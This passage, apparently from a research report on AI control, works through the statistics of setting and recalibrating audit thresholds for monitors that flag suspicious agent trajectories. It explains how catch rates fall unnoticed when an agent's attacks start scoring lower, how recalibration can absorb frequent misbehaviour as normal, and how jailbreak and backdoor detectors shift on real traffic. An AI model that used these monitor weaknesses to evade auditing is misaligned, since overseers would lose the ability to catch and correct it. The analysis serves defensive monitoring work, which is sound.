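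Correcting the threshold to get the right average can even make an audit overrun more likely. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, show a similar problem with the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm. A few charts with very long runs pull the average up, so the correction tightens the limits for every chart. In the running example, a threshold at the 10th-highest score gives $n/(k-1)$, or 111, trajectories per honest flag, averaged over calibration samples. An operator who wanted an average of exactly 100 would move to the 11th-highest score. The chance that the true flag rate exceeds 1% would then be 58%, up from 46%.

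Deng also measured detection at the guaranteed threshold. On one type of image, the best detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.974, so a random defect scored higher than a random good part about 97% of the time. At the threshold, it caught 71% of the defects on average, but 45% on the worst of three splits and 88% on the best. The area under the curve changed by only about 0.006 between splits, so most of the difference in detection probably came from where the threshold was set. There were only 33 defects, and every split used the same ones.

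### Neyman-Pearson classification

Neyman-Pearson classification uses the same binomial calculation to cap one kind of error while making the other as rare as possible. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give an algorithm that works with any method that produces scores:

1. Split the cases whose error rate needs a cap into two halves.
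2. Train the scoring method on one half and all the cases of the other kind.
3. Score the half that played no part in training.
4. For each possible threshold, compute the probability that the true error rate exceeds the cap.
5. Choose the least strict threshold for which this probability is at most 5%, or another chosen level.

An operator with a finished monitor can start at the third step. The operator should leave out any trajectories used to adjust the monitor's prompt, since the monitor may score those unusually low.

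Tong and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 simulated datasets with a 5% cap on the error rate. When a threshold met the cap on the sample, the true error rate was under the cap only about half the time. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error rate over five parts of the data, did no better, presumably because all five parts come from the same sample. The algorithm kept the true rate under the cap in at least 95% of datasets, but it made more errors of the other kind.

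In medicine, a missed disease is usually the error that needs a cap, which suggests capping missed attacks instead of flags on honest trajectories. Suppose evaluators have scores for 200 test attacks and want 95% confidence that the threshold misses at most 25% of attacks. They need to set it at the 40th-lowest attack score. That threshold misses 20% of attacks on average and flags about 1.6% of honest trajectories, so it requires about 1,560 audits a week, nearly the same number as the safety lead's threshold. The guarantee covers only attacks like those in the test, and real ones may differ.

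Someone who hasn't chosen a cap can plot the options first. For each threshold, Tong and colleagues plot an upper limit on the capped error rate against a range for the detection rate. In the running example, the 95% upper limits on the honest flag rate are about 0.9% at the 5th-highest score, 1.6% at the 10th-highest and 2.3% at the 16th-highest. Tong and colleagues tried this method on forecasts of state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing. If forecasters could accept false alarms on 40% of the other observations, a reasonable cap on the share of mass killings missed was 20%, with 90% confidence.

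Capping one error rate can leave the other large. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) caps both by using two thresholds and leaving cases between them undecided. On data about criminal reoffending, the standard algorithm kept one error rate near or below its 25% target, but the other was well above 25%. When cases could be left undecided, both rates were typically below the target. The caps apply only to cases that receive a decision.

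Undecided cases add to an audit team's work. Suppose the operator in the running example wants an honest flag rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5% among decided cases. About 9.9% of honest trajectories, or 9,900 a week, and 22% of attacks would then score between the two thresholds. Using two thresholds could work if a second monitor can check those trajectories with little compute, but 1,000 human audits a week would cover only about a tenth of them.

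### What guaranteed limits cost on control charts

The binomial calculation is exact for a single cut-off and independent trajectories. For cases with no such formula, Gandy and Kvaløy use the bootstrap. The engineer draws new samples from the reference sample, sets a limit on each in the usual way, and records how far that limit would have to move to meet the target in the original sample. The engineer then moves the real limit by the amount that would have been enough in, say, 90% of the draws.

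Tests of the adjustment used charts that add up deviations over time and should run for an average of 100 observations before a false alarm. Without the adjustment, only about half the charts met that target, and with reference samples of 50, more than a fifth averaged fewer than 50 observations before a false alarm. With the adjustment, about 90% met the target, and detection was only slightly slower.

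An operator whose calibration sample contains repeated runs could apply the same idea by resampling whole tasks. Gandy and Kvaløy caution that the tail of the distribution strongly influences charts with a single cut-off, especially in small samples, and they prefer to simulate from a fitted distribution in that case. For audit thresholds, a fitted distribution brings back the model error described earlier, so neither resampling nor simulation is very reliable with only a few tasks in the honest tail.

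Researchers disagree somewhat about how much such guarantees weaken detection. Faraz, Woodall and Heuchenne (2015), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of the S2 Control Chart with Estimated Parameters*, concluded that the adjustment did not do much harm. Goedhart and colleagues disputed this. They found that with fewer than 50 reference groups of five units, adjusted charts took 40% to 100% longer to detect a 50% rise in a process's standard deviation. With 100 or 200 groups, the increase was about 25% or less. A later paper by Does and colleagues, including Goedhart and Woodall, described the effects on detection as minimal. Sample size seems to explain most of the difference between these findings, and it matters in audits too. The manager's margin lowers the catch rate by about 9 percentage points with 1,000 calibration trajectories and by about 2 with 10,000.

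An operator can also accept a weaker guarantee. In one of Goedhart and colleagues' examples, an engineer with 50 groups first wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is within 10% of its target. The chart then has a 9% chance of needing more than 15 groups on average to detect the rise. If the engineer accepts 90% confidence and a rate up to 20% above the target, that chance falls to 3%. If the manager in the running example likewise accepts 90% confidence that the flag rate is at most 1.2%, they can use the 8th-highest score, which results in about 800 audits a week and a catch rate of 72%.

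### The price of one more audit

An operator needs to consider costs to decide whether the target should be 1%, because none of these procedures can determine that. Let $a$ be the cost of an audit, $L$ the loss that an audit prevents when it catches an attack, and $\pi$ the share of trajectories that are attacks. An audit is worthwhile if the probability that the trajectory is an attack, multiplied by $L$, is at least $a$.

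At a score where attacks are $s$ times as likely as honest trajectories, that probability is about $\pi s$ when attacks are rare. The best threshold is therefore the score where

$$\pi s L = a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s = \frac{a}{\pi L}.$$

This $s$ is the slope of the ROC curve, which is about 11.9 at a 1% flag rate in the running example. If one trajectory in a million is an attack, a trajectory exactly at the threshold has about a 1-in-84,000 chance of being one. At $100 an audit, finding one attack among such trajectories costs about $8.4 million, so a 1% flag rate is optimal only if a missed attack costs about that much. If auditors recognised only half the attacks they read, the figure would double.

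Any other threshold also implies a figure for the loss from an attack. The manager's threshold, the 5th-highest score, is optimal if that loss is about $4.0 million, and the safety lead's, the 16th-highest, is optimal if it is about $14.5 million. So their disagreement about what counts as conservative amounts to a disagreement about how bad an attack would be.

Missed attacks and false alarms need to be weighted by how much each matters, because minimising the number of mistakes gives absurd results when attacks are rare. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule for minimising mistakes, which is to flag a case only when its likelihood ratio exceeds the ratio of honest cases to attacks. With one attack per million cases, the threshold in the running example would be 6.1, and the monitor would catch about one attack in a thousand.

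### Paying for spare capacity

An operator can also keep the threshold and hire more auditors. With capacity for 1,500 audits a week, it can use the 9th-highest score and still be 95% confident of keeping up, with a catch rate of about 74%.

How much capacity to buy is a version of the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor orders papers before knowing how many customers will come, loses money on each unsold paper and loses a sale for each one missing. Let $c_o$ be the cost of an audit slot that nobody uses, and $c_u$ the cost of a flag that nobody audits, over and above what auditing it would have cost. One more slot is worth buying as long as $c_u$ times the chance of using it exceeds $c_o$ times the chance that it stays idle. The best capacity $C$ therefore satisfies

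$$P(X \le C) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o},$$

where $X$ is the number of flags in a week. If an unaudited flag costs nine times as much as an idle slot, the operator should buy enough capacity for 90% of cases. With the threshold at the 10th-highest score, that is about 1,420 slots a week.

*A Method for Staffing Large Call Centers Based on Stochastic Fluid Models* (Harrison and Zeevi, 2005) reduces the staffing of call centres with uncertain demand to a newsvendor problem of this kind, balancing staff costs against callers who give up. Square-root staffing, a traditional alternative, adds a margin proportional to the square root of the expected load. *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi, 2010) found that square-root staffing fails when uncertainty about the average load outweighs random variation around it, while the newsvendor answer is "surprisingly accurate".

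The running example shows this clearly, because threshold error has ten times the standard deviation of chance variation from week to week. A square-root margin meant to cover 90% of weeks would give about 1,040 slots, but there is a 41% chance that the true flag rate is above that level.

The right cost ratio depends on the order in which auditors read. At the prices above, reading a flag is worth about $630 on average, because about one in 13,000 is an attack. If auditors choose flags at random and a slot costs $100, the ratio is a little over five to one, which justifies about 1,310 slots. If they read the highest scores first, the flags left unread are the least suspicious. Anything outside the top 1% is worth less than $100 to read, so 1,000 slots are enough even when the threshold is far too low. Sorting the queue by score could save the operator around 300 slots a week, if the scores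 rank flagged trajectories well.

The newsvendor rule assumes that unread flags expire at the end of the week. If they carry over into a backlog instead, the operator has a reason to buy more audit slots, but it needs the extra slots only briefly if it can change its staffing after the first week's count.

### When attack rates and losses are in doubt

Few operators could justify a figure of one attack per million, or a loss of $8.4 million. The two figures affect the threshold strongly, but only through their product. The table holds the attack rate at one per million and varies the loss. Changing the attack rate by the same factor would have the same effect.

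| Loss from a missed attack | Optimal flag rate | Audits a week | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.84 million | 0.1% | 100 | 46% |
| $2.8 million | 0.36% | 360 | 62% |
| $8.4 million | 1.0% | 1,000 | 75% |
| $25 million | 2.5% | 2,500 | 85% |
| $84 million | 6.0% | 6,000 | 93% |

The newsvendor rule is much less sensitive. If the cost ratio is three to one instead of nine to one, the best capacity falls from 1,420 slots to 1,190, and at 27 to one it rises to 1,630. A threefold error in either direction changes the capacity by about 15%, whereas in the table an error of that size changes the number of audits by a factor of about 2.5 or more.

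Uncertainty about the loss also matters more than the threshold error. At a loss of $8.4 million, audits and expected losses together cost about $310,000 a week at the best threshold. This total rises by at most 6% across the central 90% range of true flag rates, from 0.54% to 1.57%. But if the operator flags 1% and the loss is really $84 million, the total is about 80% higher than it would be at the best threshold for that loss. If the loss is really $0.84 million, the total is more than twice what it would be at the best threshold for that loss.

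An operator that can't decide between these losses should use their average rather than the middle one, because expected cost is proportional to the loss. If losses of $0.84 million, $8.4 million and $84 million are equally likely, the average is $31 million and the best flag rate is about 2.9%. A large loss therefore favours a lower threshold even when it is uncertain.

A year without detected attacks can put an upper limit on the attack rate, but not a lower limit above zero. If an operator with a 75% catch rate and perfect auditors found no attacks among 5.2 million trajectories that year, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.8 per million. The record might be of little use for estimating a new model's attack rate.

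These difficulties are the best argument for a fixed confidence level. Tong, Xia and colleagues recommend the Neyman-Pearson approach when people can't agree on how serious each type of error is, or when weighing the errors against each other would be morally unacceptable, as in some medical decisions. The guarantee needs only honest scores, an outsider can check the arithmetic, and nobody can shift the threshold by arguing for a different estimate of the loss.

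A fixed level still involves the trade-off, because any threshold implies a dollar loss from a missed attack. It probably makes sense to base the cap on audit capacity, use a tolerance limit to choose the rank, and then calculate the implied loss. If the people responsible for the deployment think a missed attack would cost $100 million and the threshold implies $4 million, the operator needs more auditors or a better monitor, and more calibration data won't help much.

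### Selective auditing

The procedures so far set a threshold before launch. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that adjusts the threshold during operation to limit the share of errors that escape audit. The method needs no calibration sample and makes no assumptions about the quality of the scores.

Auditors read everything above the threshold and a random fraction $\gamma$ of everything below it. When an audit above the threshold finds an attack, the threshold rises slightly. When a spot check below it finds one, the threshold falls much further, because that attack represents about $1/\gamma$ unread attacks. If the target is to miss 25% of attacks and auditors spot-check 1% of the trajectories below the threshold, one attack found by a spot check lowers the threshold as much as 296 attacks found above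 it raise it.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), which introduced a similar method, explains that the spot checks are necessary because without them the system could drift into accepting nearly everything, and would then get almost no feedback to correct the mistake.

Let $n_T$ be the expected number of errors so far and $\eta$ the step size of the threshold updates. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected number of unaudited errors, as a share of all expected errors, differs from its target by at most

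$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n_T}.$$

This works well when errors are common. In one test, the system screened 7,040 language model responses to harmful requests, about 30% of which people had judged unsafe. GPT-5.4 voted eight times on each response, and the share of "safe" votes served as the confidence score. The missed share stayed close to its target. On a second set of 1,361 responses, some of them disguised to fool automated judges, two of the three versions of the method slightly exceeded the target.

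The guarantee is uninformative when attacks are rare. At one attack per million, the operator in the running example would expect about five a year. After a year of 1% spot checks, the bound would be more than 19, which rules nothing out because the missed share can't exceed 1. Getting within 5 percentage points would take at least 2,000 attacks, or nearly 400 years. The spot checks would add 990 audits a week and find a missed attack about once every 77 years.

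Gibbs and colleagues offer a version for rare errors that limits missed errors as a share of all decisions. After a year in this deployment, its margin would still be at least 19 per million, far above the attack rate. The method seems better suited to frequent problems, such as agents exceeding their permissions, where auditors find enough cases to adjust the threshold.

The guarantee also assumes that auditors are always right and that every audit uses the same resources. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) partly relaxes the second assumption with a method that learns which of several lightweight checkers to use before turning to a more resource-intensive one, but the method still relies on the resource-intensive check for feedback. If human auditors miss sabotage about as often as Shenoy and colleagues found, the threshold would adjust only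 to the errors the auditors recognise, and the true share of missed attacks could be much higher than the target.

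## When live traffic differs from the calibration sample

The guarantees so far assume that live honest trajectories score like those in the calibration sample. Deng states that the tolerance limit holds for a fixed distribution of normal scores and does not extend to a change of domain. In deployment, users bring new kinds of task, and new teams start using the agent. The developer may update the agent, so the same tasks produce different trajectories. The operator may also update the monitor, so the same trajectories get different scores. More calibration data from before the change would only give a more precise estimate of a distribution that no longer applies.

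### A new type of task

Suppose a new type of task makes up 5% of traffic in the running example, and the monitor flags 10% of it. It still flags 1% of everything else, so the overall honest flag rate is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 1.45\%.$$

The monitor flags about 207 of the roughly 14,300 trajectories each day instead of 143. The daily count has a standard deviation of only about 12 from chance alone, so the auditors would notice the increase on the first day.

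They can't determine the cause from the count alone, because calibration error by itself puts the true flag rate above 1.45% about 9% of the time. The cause matters because a catch rate measured at a threshold shifted by calibration error is still valid, but if a new type of task raised the flag rate, evaluators may never have tested attacks within it.

With a fixed audit budget, the workload wouldn't change. If scores for the new type are also normal with a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off for the top 1% rises from 2.33 to 2.48. The new type then accounts for 38% of the audits, and the catch rate falls from 75% to 70%. An operator with a fixed budget should therefore track the live cut-off as well as the number of audits.

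### How far flag rates move on real traffic

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on jailbreak detectors. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, and one simpler baseline, on four language models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users.

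The MTK detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the real prompts, depending on the language model. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded the 5% target. Sampling error can't explain most of the excess, because with 200 calibration prompts it should rarely push the flag rate above about 9%. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts also gave lower flag rates than thresholds set on curated prompts.

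Recalibrating on about 1,000 real prompts lowered MTK's flag rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detector then caught fewer attacks. On one model, its average catch rate over twelve attack families fell from 97% to 57%, and the rates for individual families then ranged from 3% to 96%. For one family, the catch rate rose from 11% to 100% as the flag rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. That is an average ROC slope of about 40, so a small threshold error in that range could determine whether the detector catches nearly all of these attacks or very few.

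The study used single prompts, which are much simpler than agent trajectories. Tehabsim and colleagues caution that their two sets of real prompts don't represent every deployment. Thresholds transferred better between those two sets than from the curated set, but not exactly.

Recalibration doesn't always reduce detection this much. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, from how often the model accepts words proposed by a smaller draft model. The average acceptance rate on clean inputs was about 0.68 for news summaries and 0.83 for mathematics problems, so a threshold set on one could be badly wrong for the other. But the average for triggered inputs was far below the clean scores in all four domains tested. When attacks score that far from clean inputs, an operator can move the threshold with little loss of detection. The loss is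 larger when many attacks score just beyond the old threshold.

### Why errors in the catch rate stay hidden

Honest traffic provides thousands of measurements of the flag rate every day but hardly any information about the catch rate. Suppose an update to the agent makes its attacks look more ordinary, lowering their average score from 3 to 2, while honest scores stay the same. The catch rate falls from 75% to 37%, but the number of flags barely changes.

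At one attack per million trajectories, the deployment has about 5.2 attacks a year. Auditors would catch an average of 3.9 of them a year before the update and 1.9 after it. Even without the update, they would catch two or fewer in about 25% of years, so the operator could wait several years without learning that the monitor had got much worse. Testing the monitor on 20 fresh attacks would probably reveal the decline in one evaluation, since the monitor would flag about seven of them instead of 15.

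Operators can detect a change from honest traffic if it affects honest and attack scores together. If an update lowers every score by 0.5, the catch rate falls to 57% and the number of flags drops from 143 a day to about 34. Operators should therefore investigate a sudden fall in flags as seriously as a rise, even though it gives the auditors less work.

### Comparing flags with a prediction interval

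The quickest check is to compare the day's number of flags with the range the operator should expect. Before launch, this range has to allow for both threshold error and random daily variation, which gives a 95% prediction interval of about 65 to 247 flags. The 207 flags from the example are well inside it.

After a normal first week, the operator knows the flag rate much more precisely, and the interval for a single day narrows to about 118 to 168 flags. A jump to 207 now means something has changed since launch, because an error in the threshold would have had the same effect from the first day. If related trajectories produce a design effect of 3.7, the interval widens to about 95 to 191, which still excludes 207.

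### Breaking flags down by task type

If the count is outside its interval, or the deployment has no history yet, the operator can break the flags down by task type. In the example, the new type accounts for about 715 trajectories a day, and about 72 of them are flagged. If an unlucky threshold had raised the flag rate equally for every type, about ten would be flagged.

The calibration sample is a poor baseline for this comparison because it has only ten trajectories above the threshold, often none or one for a given type. The operator can instead compare types with one another or with an earlier week of live traffic. It can break flags down by user, tool and agent version in the same way. If it releases a new agent to half of its users first, it can compare the old and new versions on the same days.

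A breakdown by task type also produces false alarms. With 20 task types and a daily 5% test for each, about one type a day will look unusual by chance. The operator may also have no label for the type that matters, in which case the auditors reading the flags could be the first to notice what the flags have in common.

### Backtesting the flag rate

Banks have a standard test for a closely related problem. A bank's value-at-risk at the 1% level is a loss that it should exceed on 1% of days, and a backtest compares this figure with actual losses. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, describes several such tests. One of the earliest comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. For $X$ flags among $N$ trajectories, an observed rate $\hat f = X/N$ and a target rate $\alpha$, the statistic is

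$$\text{POF} = 2\log\left[\left(\frac{1-\hat f}{1-\alpha}\right)^{N-X}\left(\frac{\hat f}{\alpha}\right)^{X}\right].$$

POF stands for "proportion of failures". The statistic is zero when the observed rate equals the target and grows as the two move apart. If the true rate is $\alpha$ and trajectories are independent, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. For 207 flags among 14,300 trajectories it is about 25, a value that would occur by chance less than once in a million days. Dividing by a design effect of 3.7 leaves about 7, which is still strong evidence that the true rate differs from $\alpha$.

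A rejection means only that the rate probably isn't 1%. In the running example, the test would reject 1% on the first day for about 60% of calibration samples, even with no change in traffic. Bank regulators allow for a similar ambiguity. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* puts a bank in a green zone for up to four excess losses in 250 days, an amber zone for five to nine and a red zone for ten or more. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of falling in the amber or red zone. The committee acknowledges that both accurate and inaccurate models can fall in the amber zone, and it requires banks to document an explanation for every excess loss.

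Banks have little data for these tests. Campbell reports that one year of daily results gives the test only a 65% chance of detecting a model whose true rate is 3% instead of 1%, and two years gives it about a 90% chance. An audit operator gets far more data in a day, but for a task type with about 250 trajectories a week, a week would provide only as much information as a bank gets in a year.

Kupiec's test also doesn't account for the order of events. Campbell describes a test by Christoffersen that checks whether an excess loss is more likely on the day after another one. An operator could likewise check whether a trajectory is more likely to be flagged when the previous one from the same team was flagged. This would reveal clusters of flags that a test of the average rate can't detect.

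Any of these tests will also give a false alarm about once every 20 days if run daily at the 5% level. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring with five common drift detectors. One of them, the population stability index, gave frequent false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 cases.

A monitor that treats an estimated reference rate as exact can raise many more false alarms. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a monitor that counts low-confidence classifications on 90 streams of data with no drift. When its alarm threshold treated the estimated rate as exact, the monitor raised an alarm on 87 streams. With a threshold calibrated by replaying drift-free data, it raised an alarm on 8. But at a looser setting, which allowed 0.30 false alarms per stream, the monitor raised an alarm on all 90 streams with either threshold.

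Sequential methods can control false alarms during continuous monitoring, but they don't identify the cause of an alarm. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) detects any sustained change in a model's calibration, including an improvement.

### Recalibrating on live traffic

Once the operator has identified a lasting change, it can set a new threshold from live scores. One week supplies 100,000 trajectories, so the threshold for a 1% flag rate is the 1,000th-highest score. The standard deviation of the true flag rate is then about 3% of the target, compared with 31% for the original sample. By Berlin's planning rule, half a day of traffic is enough to get within 25% of the target. The week must still resemble the weeks that follow, and its trajectories must be honest.

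The data the operator needs depends on what changed. After an update to the monitor, the operator can rescore stored trajectories before the new version goes live. Berlin's method recalibrates at every model release so that a calibrated score keeps the same meaning. After an update to the agent, stored trajectories are less useful because the new agent may behave differently on the same tasks. If only the mix of tasks has changed, the operator can give more weight to calibration trajectories from the task types that have become more common. This won't work for a new task type, which has no trajectories to reweight.

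### Attacks in the live sample

Live traffic may contain attacks that nobody has noticed. They tend to score high, so they take up places near the top of the ranking and push the threshold up. If a sample of $N$ trajectories includes $m$ unnoticed attacks, the 1% threshold satisfies

$$(N - m)\,f(\tau) + m\,c(\tau) = 0.01N,$$

where $f$ is the honest flag rate and $c$ the catch rate. The table solves this for one week in the running example.

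| Unnoticed attacks among 100,000 trajectories | Threshold | Honest flag rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 1.00% | 75% |
| 100 | 2.35 | 0.93% | 74% |
| 500 | 2.48 | 0.65% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 2.67 | 0.38% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 3.85 | 0.006% | 20% |

A few attacks in the data used for recalibration make no practical difference to the threshold. But if an agent misbehaves often, recalibration would count its misbehaviour as normal, and less of it would be flagged.

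Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found the same pattern in experiments on six image datasets. With a target flag rate of 1%, contamination of 1%, 3% and 5% reduced the actual rate to 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4%. The detector caught about 86%, 65% and 51% as many outliers as it would have with a clean sample. Contamination can push the flag rate above its target if the outliers score lower than normal cases, though Bashari and colleagues consider this less common in practice.

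Deleting the highest scores without checking them is a poor remedy because it also removes honest trajectories. In the same experiments, removing as many top scores as there were outliers raised the flag rate to 1.7%, 2.7% and 3.6%. Statisticians who design control charts often use robust estimators, which reduce the influence of extreme values, as Does and colleagues note. These estimators are risky for an audit threshold because the operator needs to measure the extreme honest scores.

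Bashari and colleagues instead had the 50 highest-scoring cases labelled and removed only the confirmed outliers. This restored the flag rate to 1.0% when contamination was 1% or 3%, and to 0.8% when it was 5%. It also recovered most of the lost detection. Labelling 50 randomly chosen cases was useless at a 1% target, because 50 cases are too few to set a threshold for that target.

An audit team already does much of this work, because it reads about 1,000 high-scoring trajectories a week. The operator can remove the attacks the team confirms before recalibrating. But attacks that auditors mistake for honest work stay in the sample, and Shenoy and colleagues' results suggest that such mistakes could be common. It therefore seems wise to compare each new threshold with the original and to investigate a large rise before adopting the new threshold.

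### Measuring the catch rate again

When the threshold changes, evaluators need to estimate the catch rate again. If nothing else has changed, they can use the saved attack scores. After a monitor update, they can rescore the saved attack trajectories, but after an agent update they need to run new attacks. They also need new attacks for a new type of task, because harmful actions may be harder to distinguish from honest ones in that setting. With fifty attacks on the new type of task, they could estimate a 75% catch rate to within about 12 percentage points.

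The operator might prefer a separate threshold for each type of task, so that the monitor flags 1% of honest work in each. For the new type, the threshold would be 3.37. If attacks there still score 3 on average, the monitor would catch only 36% of them, so equal flag rates can leave one type much less protected than the others.

### Thresholds that adjust automatically

An operator could also let the threshold adjust after every trajectory. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method of this kind for prediction intervals, which adjusts the target error rate. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that adjusts the threshold directly. Applied to audits, it would be

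$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the monitor flags trajectory $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. With a 1% target, each flag raises the threshold by $0.99\eta$ and each unflagged trajectory lowers it by $0.01\eta$. The two balance when the monitor flags 1% of trajectories.

If scores span a range of width $B$ and the threshold starts within it, the number of flags after $T$ trajectories differs from $\alpha T$ by at most $(B+\eta)/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. This holds for any sequence of data, including one with sudden changes. With a range of 10 and a step of 0.05, the limit is 201 flags, so the flag rate can be off by at most 0.2 percentage points over a week and 1.4 points over a day. The daily limit is too loose to be useful.

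The drawback is that the threshold keeps moving even when traffic is stable. In the running example, a step of 0.05 would give the true flag rate a standard deviation of about 0.26 percentage points, only slightly below the 0.31 points from the original calibration sample. The catch rate would vary by about 3 points. A step of 0.005 would reduce the flag rate's standard deviation to about 0.08 points, but the threshold would take roughly half a day, instead of about an hour, to respond to a change, and the guarantee would be ten times looser.

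Gui and colleagues proved that this drawback is partly unavoidable. Even with a perfect threshold, chance gives the flag count a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, or about 230 flags a year in the running example. A method that has to keep the total much closer to its target than that must keep moving the threshold to offset chance variation. For looser limits, they give a method that uses ordinary calibration and overrides it only when the limit requires. On stable data, its error grows no faster than that of ordinary calibration, but this result describes long-run growth, not performance in a particular week. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that adapts faster by also revising past errors. It keeps the long-run guarantee because the update rule stays the same.

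None of these guarantees covers the catch rate. If the agent starts to misbehave more often, the number of flags rises, and an automatic rule raises the threshold until the monitor flags 1% again. This is the contamination problem, repeated at each update. An operator can reduce the risk by leaving confirmed attacks out of the update and requiring a person to approve any increase in the threshold beyond a set limit. The operator should also record the threshold applied to each trajectory, so that evaluators can calculate the catch rate at the thresholds actually used.

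## Reporting uncertainty at the scale of a deployment

The variance formula for the catch rate covers threshold error and chance variation in the attack sample. A real deployment usually has further complications, such as repeated runs, flags that nobody reads and auditors who miss attacks. Simulating all of these together is easier than deriving a formula for each combination. The operator can extend the bootstrap described earlier for medical tests to repeat the whole evaluation thousands of times on resampled data.

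*Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints* notes that researchers very rarely estimate how variable their chosen cut-offs are. It cites a review of 27 studies of one depression questionnaire, which together reported 17 different "optimal" cut-offs, from 7 to 27.

### Resampling the whole procedure

Each draw has six steps:

1. Draw honest tasks from the calibration sample with replacement, as many as it contains, keeping all the runs of each task.
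2. Set a new threshold on the resample by the original rule, which in the running example is the 10th-highest score.
3. Find the share of the original calibration sample that scores at or above the new threshold. This stands in for the true honest flag rate.
4. Resample the attacks, by whole strategy if each strategy has several attempts, and compute the catch rate. For a fixed budget, use the new threshold. For a frozen threshold, use the one actually in operation.
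5. Compute the week's audits. For a fixed budget, this is the budget. For a frozen threshold, draw the number of flags from a binomial distribution with the flag rate from step 3.
6. Apply the overflow rule, the coverage, the auditors' accuracy and the assumed number of attempts to get a safety estimate.

The interval to report is the middle 95% of the results. Robin and colleagues found that 10,000 draws give a fair estimate of the second significant digit, while 2,000 give only the first. Step 3 has to use the original sample because the flag rate measured on the resample would be about ten in a thousand every time.

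In the running example, with a fixed budget, 200 test attacks and perfect auditors, the catch rates range from about 65% to 84%. If the operator skips step 2 and uses the same threshold in every draw, the rates range from about 69% to 81%. That interval is too narrow for a fixed budget, because the evaluators' threshold is only an estimate of the live cut-off, and using the same estimate in every draw leaves its error out of the spread. With a frozen threshold, the narrower interval is right for the catch rate, because auditors use that same threshold in deployment.

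Other fields follow the same rule. *Estimating the cumulative incidence of SARS-CoV-2 with imperfect serological tests* resamples the blood samples used to calibrate an antibody test, then the population survey, so that its interval includes the sampling error from both. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) re-estimates a parameter of its curve in every draw, and reports that holding the parameter fixed can make intervals contain the true value much less often than they should.

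A frozen threshold can still make the safety estimate very uncertain if auditors can complete only 1,000 audits a week and choose among flags at random. The effective catch rate then ranges from about 44% to 80% over all draws, although the catch rate at the threshold ranges only from 69% to 81%.

Resampling is limited in the honest tail because a new threshold can only be one of the existing scores. In about 97% of draws, it is one of the 13 scores from the 5th-highest to the 17th-highest. The operator can avoid this by drawing the flag rate from its Beta distribution, provided that trajectories are independent and scores are continuous. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* similarly uses Beta and binomial draws to get intervals for an updated diagnostic model.

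Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested ways of resampling texts when each person had written several. Drawing people and then texts within each person was more accurate than drawing people and keeping all of each person's texts together, as long as people had written a moderate number. With only a few texts per person, drawing in two stages gave intervals that were too wide. An operator who runs each task several times faces the same choice, and with only three runs per task should probably draw tasks and keep each task's runs together.

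Anglin also found that the ordinary bootstrap is among the least accurate methods when a rate is close to 0 or 1. If evaluators catch all 200 attacks, every resample also has a catch rate of 100%, so the interval has no width. Anglin's remedy, much like Zhou and Qin's, is to add one or two artificial successes and the same number of artificial failures before resampling.

### Finding the input that matters most

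A sensitivity table is a quick check that doesn't require simulation. This one varies the true honest flag rate at the calibration threshold from half to twice the target. With a fixed budget, live auditing catches 75% of attacks in every row, so it catches all of five independent attempts 24% of the time.

| True flag rate | Audits a week if the threshold is frozen | Catch rate in the evaluation | Error in the catch rate if the budget is fixed | Computed chance of catching all five attempts |
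|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 66% | −9 points | 13% |
| 0.75% | 750 | 71% | −4 points | 19% |
| 1.0% | 1,000 | 75% | 0 | 24% |
| 1.25% | 1,250 | 78% | +3 points | 28% |
| 1.5% | 1,500 | 80% | +5 points | 32% |
| 2.0% | 2,000 | 83% | +8 points | 39% |

There is only about a 4% chance that the true rate is outside this range.

To compare how much the flag rate and other inputs contribute to the uncertainty, the operator can fix each input in turn at its best estimate, rerun the simulation and measure how much the variance of the result falls. In the fixed-budget case, if auditors recognised 90 of 100 flagged attacks in a test, removing threshold error would cut the variance by about 48%, removing sampling error in the attack sample by 31%, and removing sampling error in the auditor test by 21%. A larger sample of honest trajectories would therefore help most. These shares hardly change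 if the audit must catch all five independent attempts, because raising the catch probability to the fifth power multiplies every relative error by about five.

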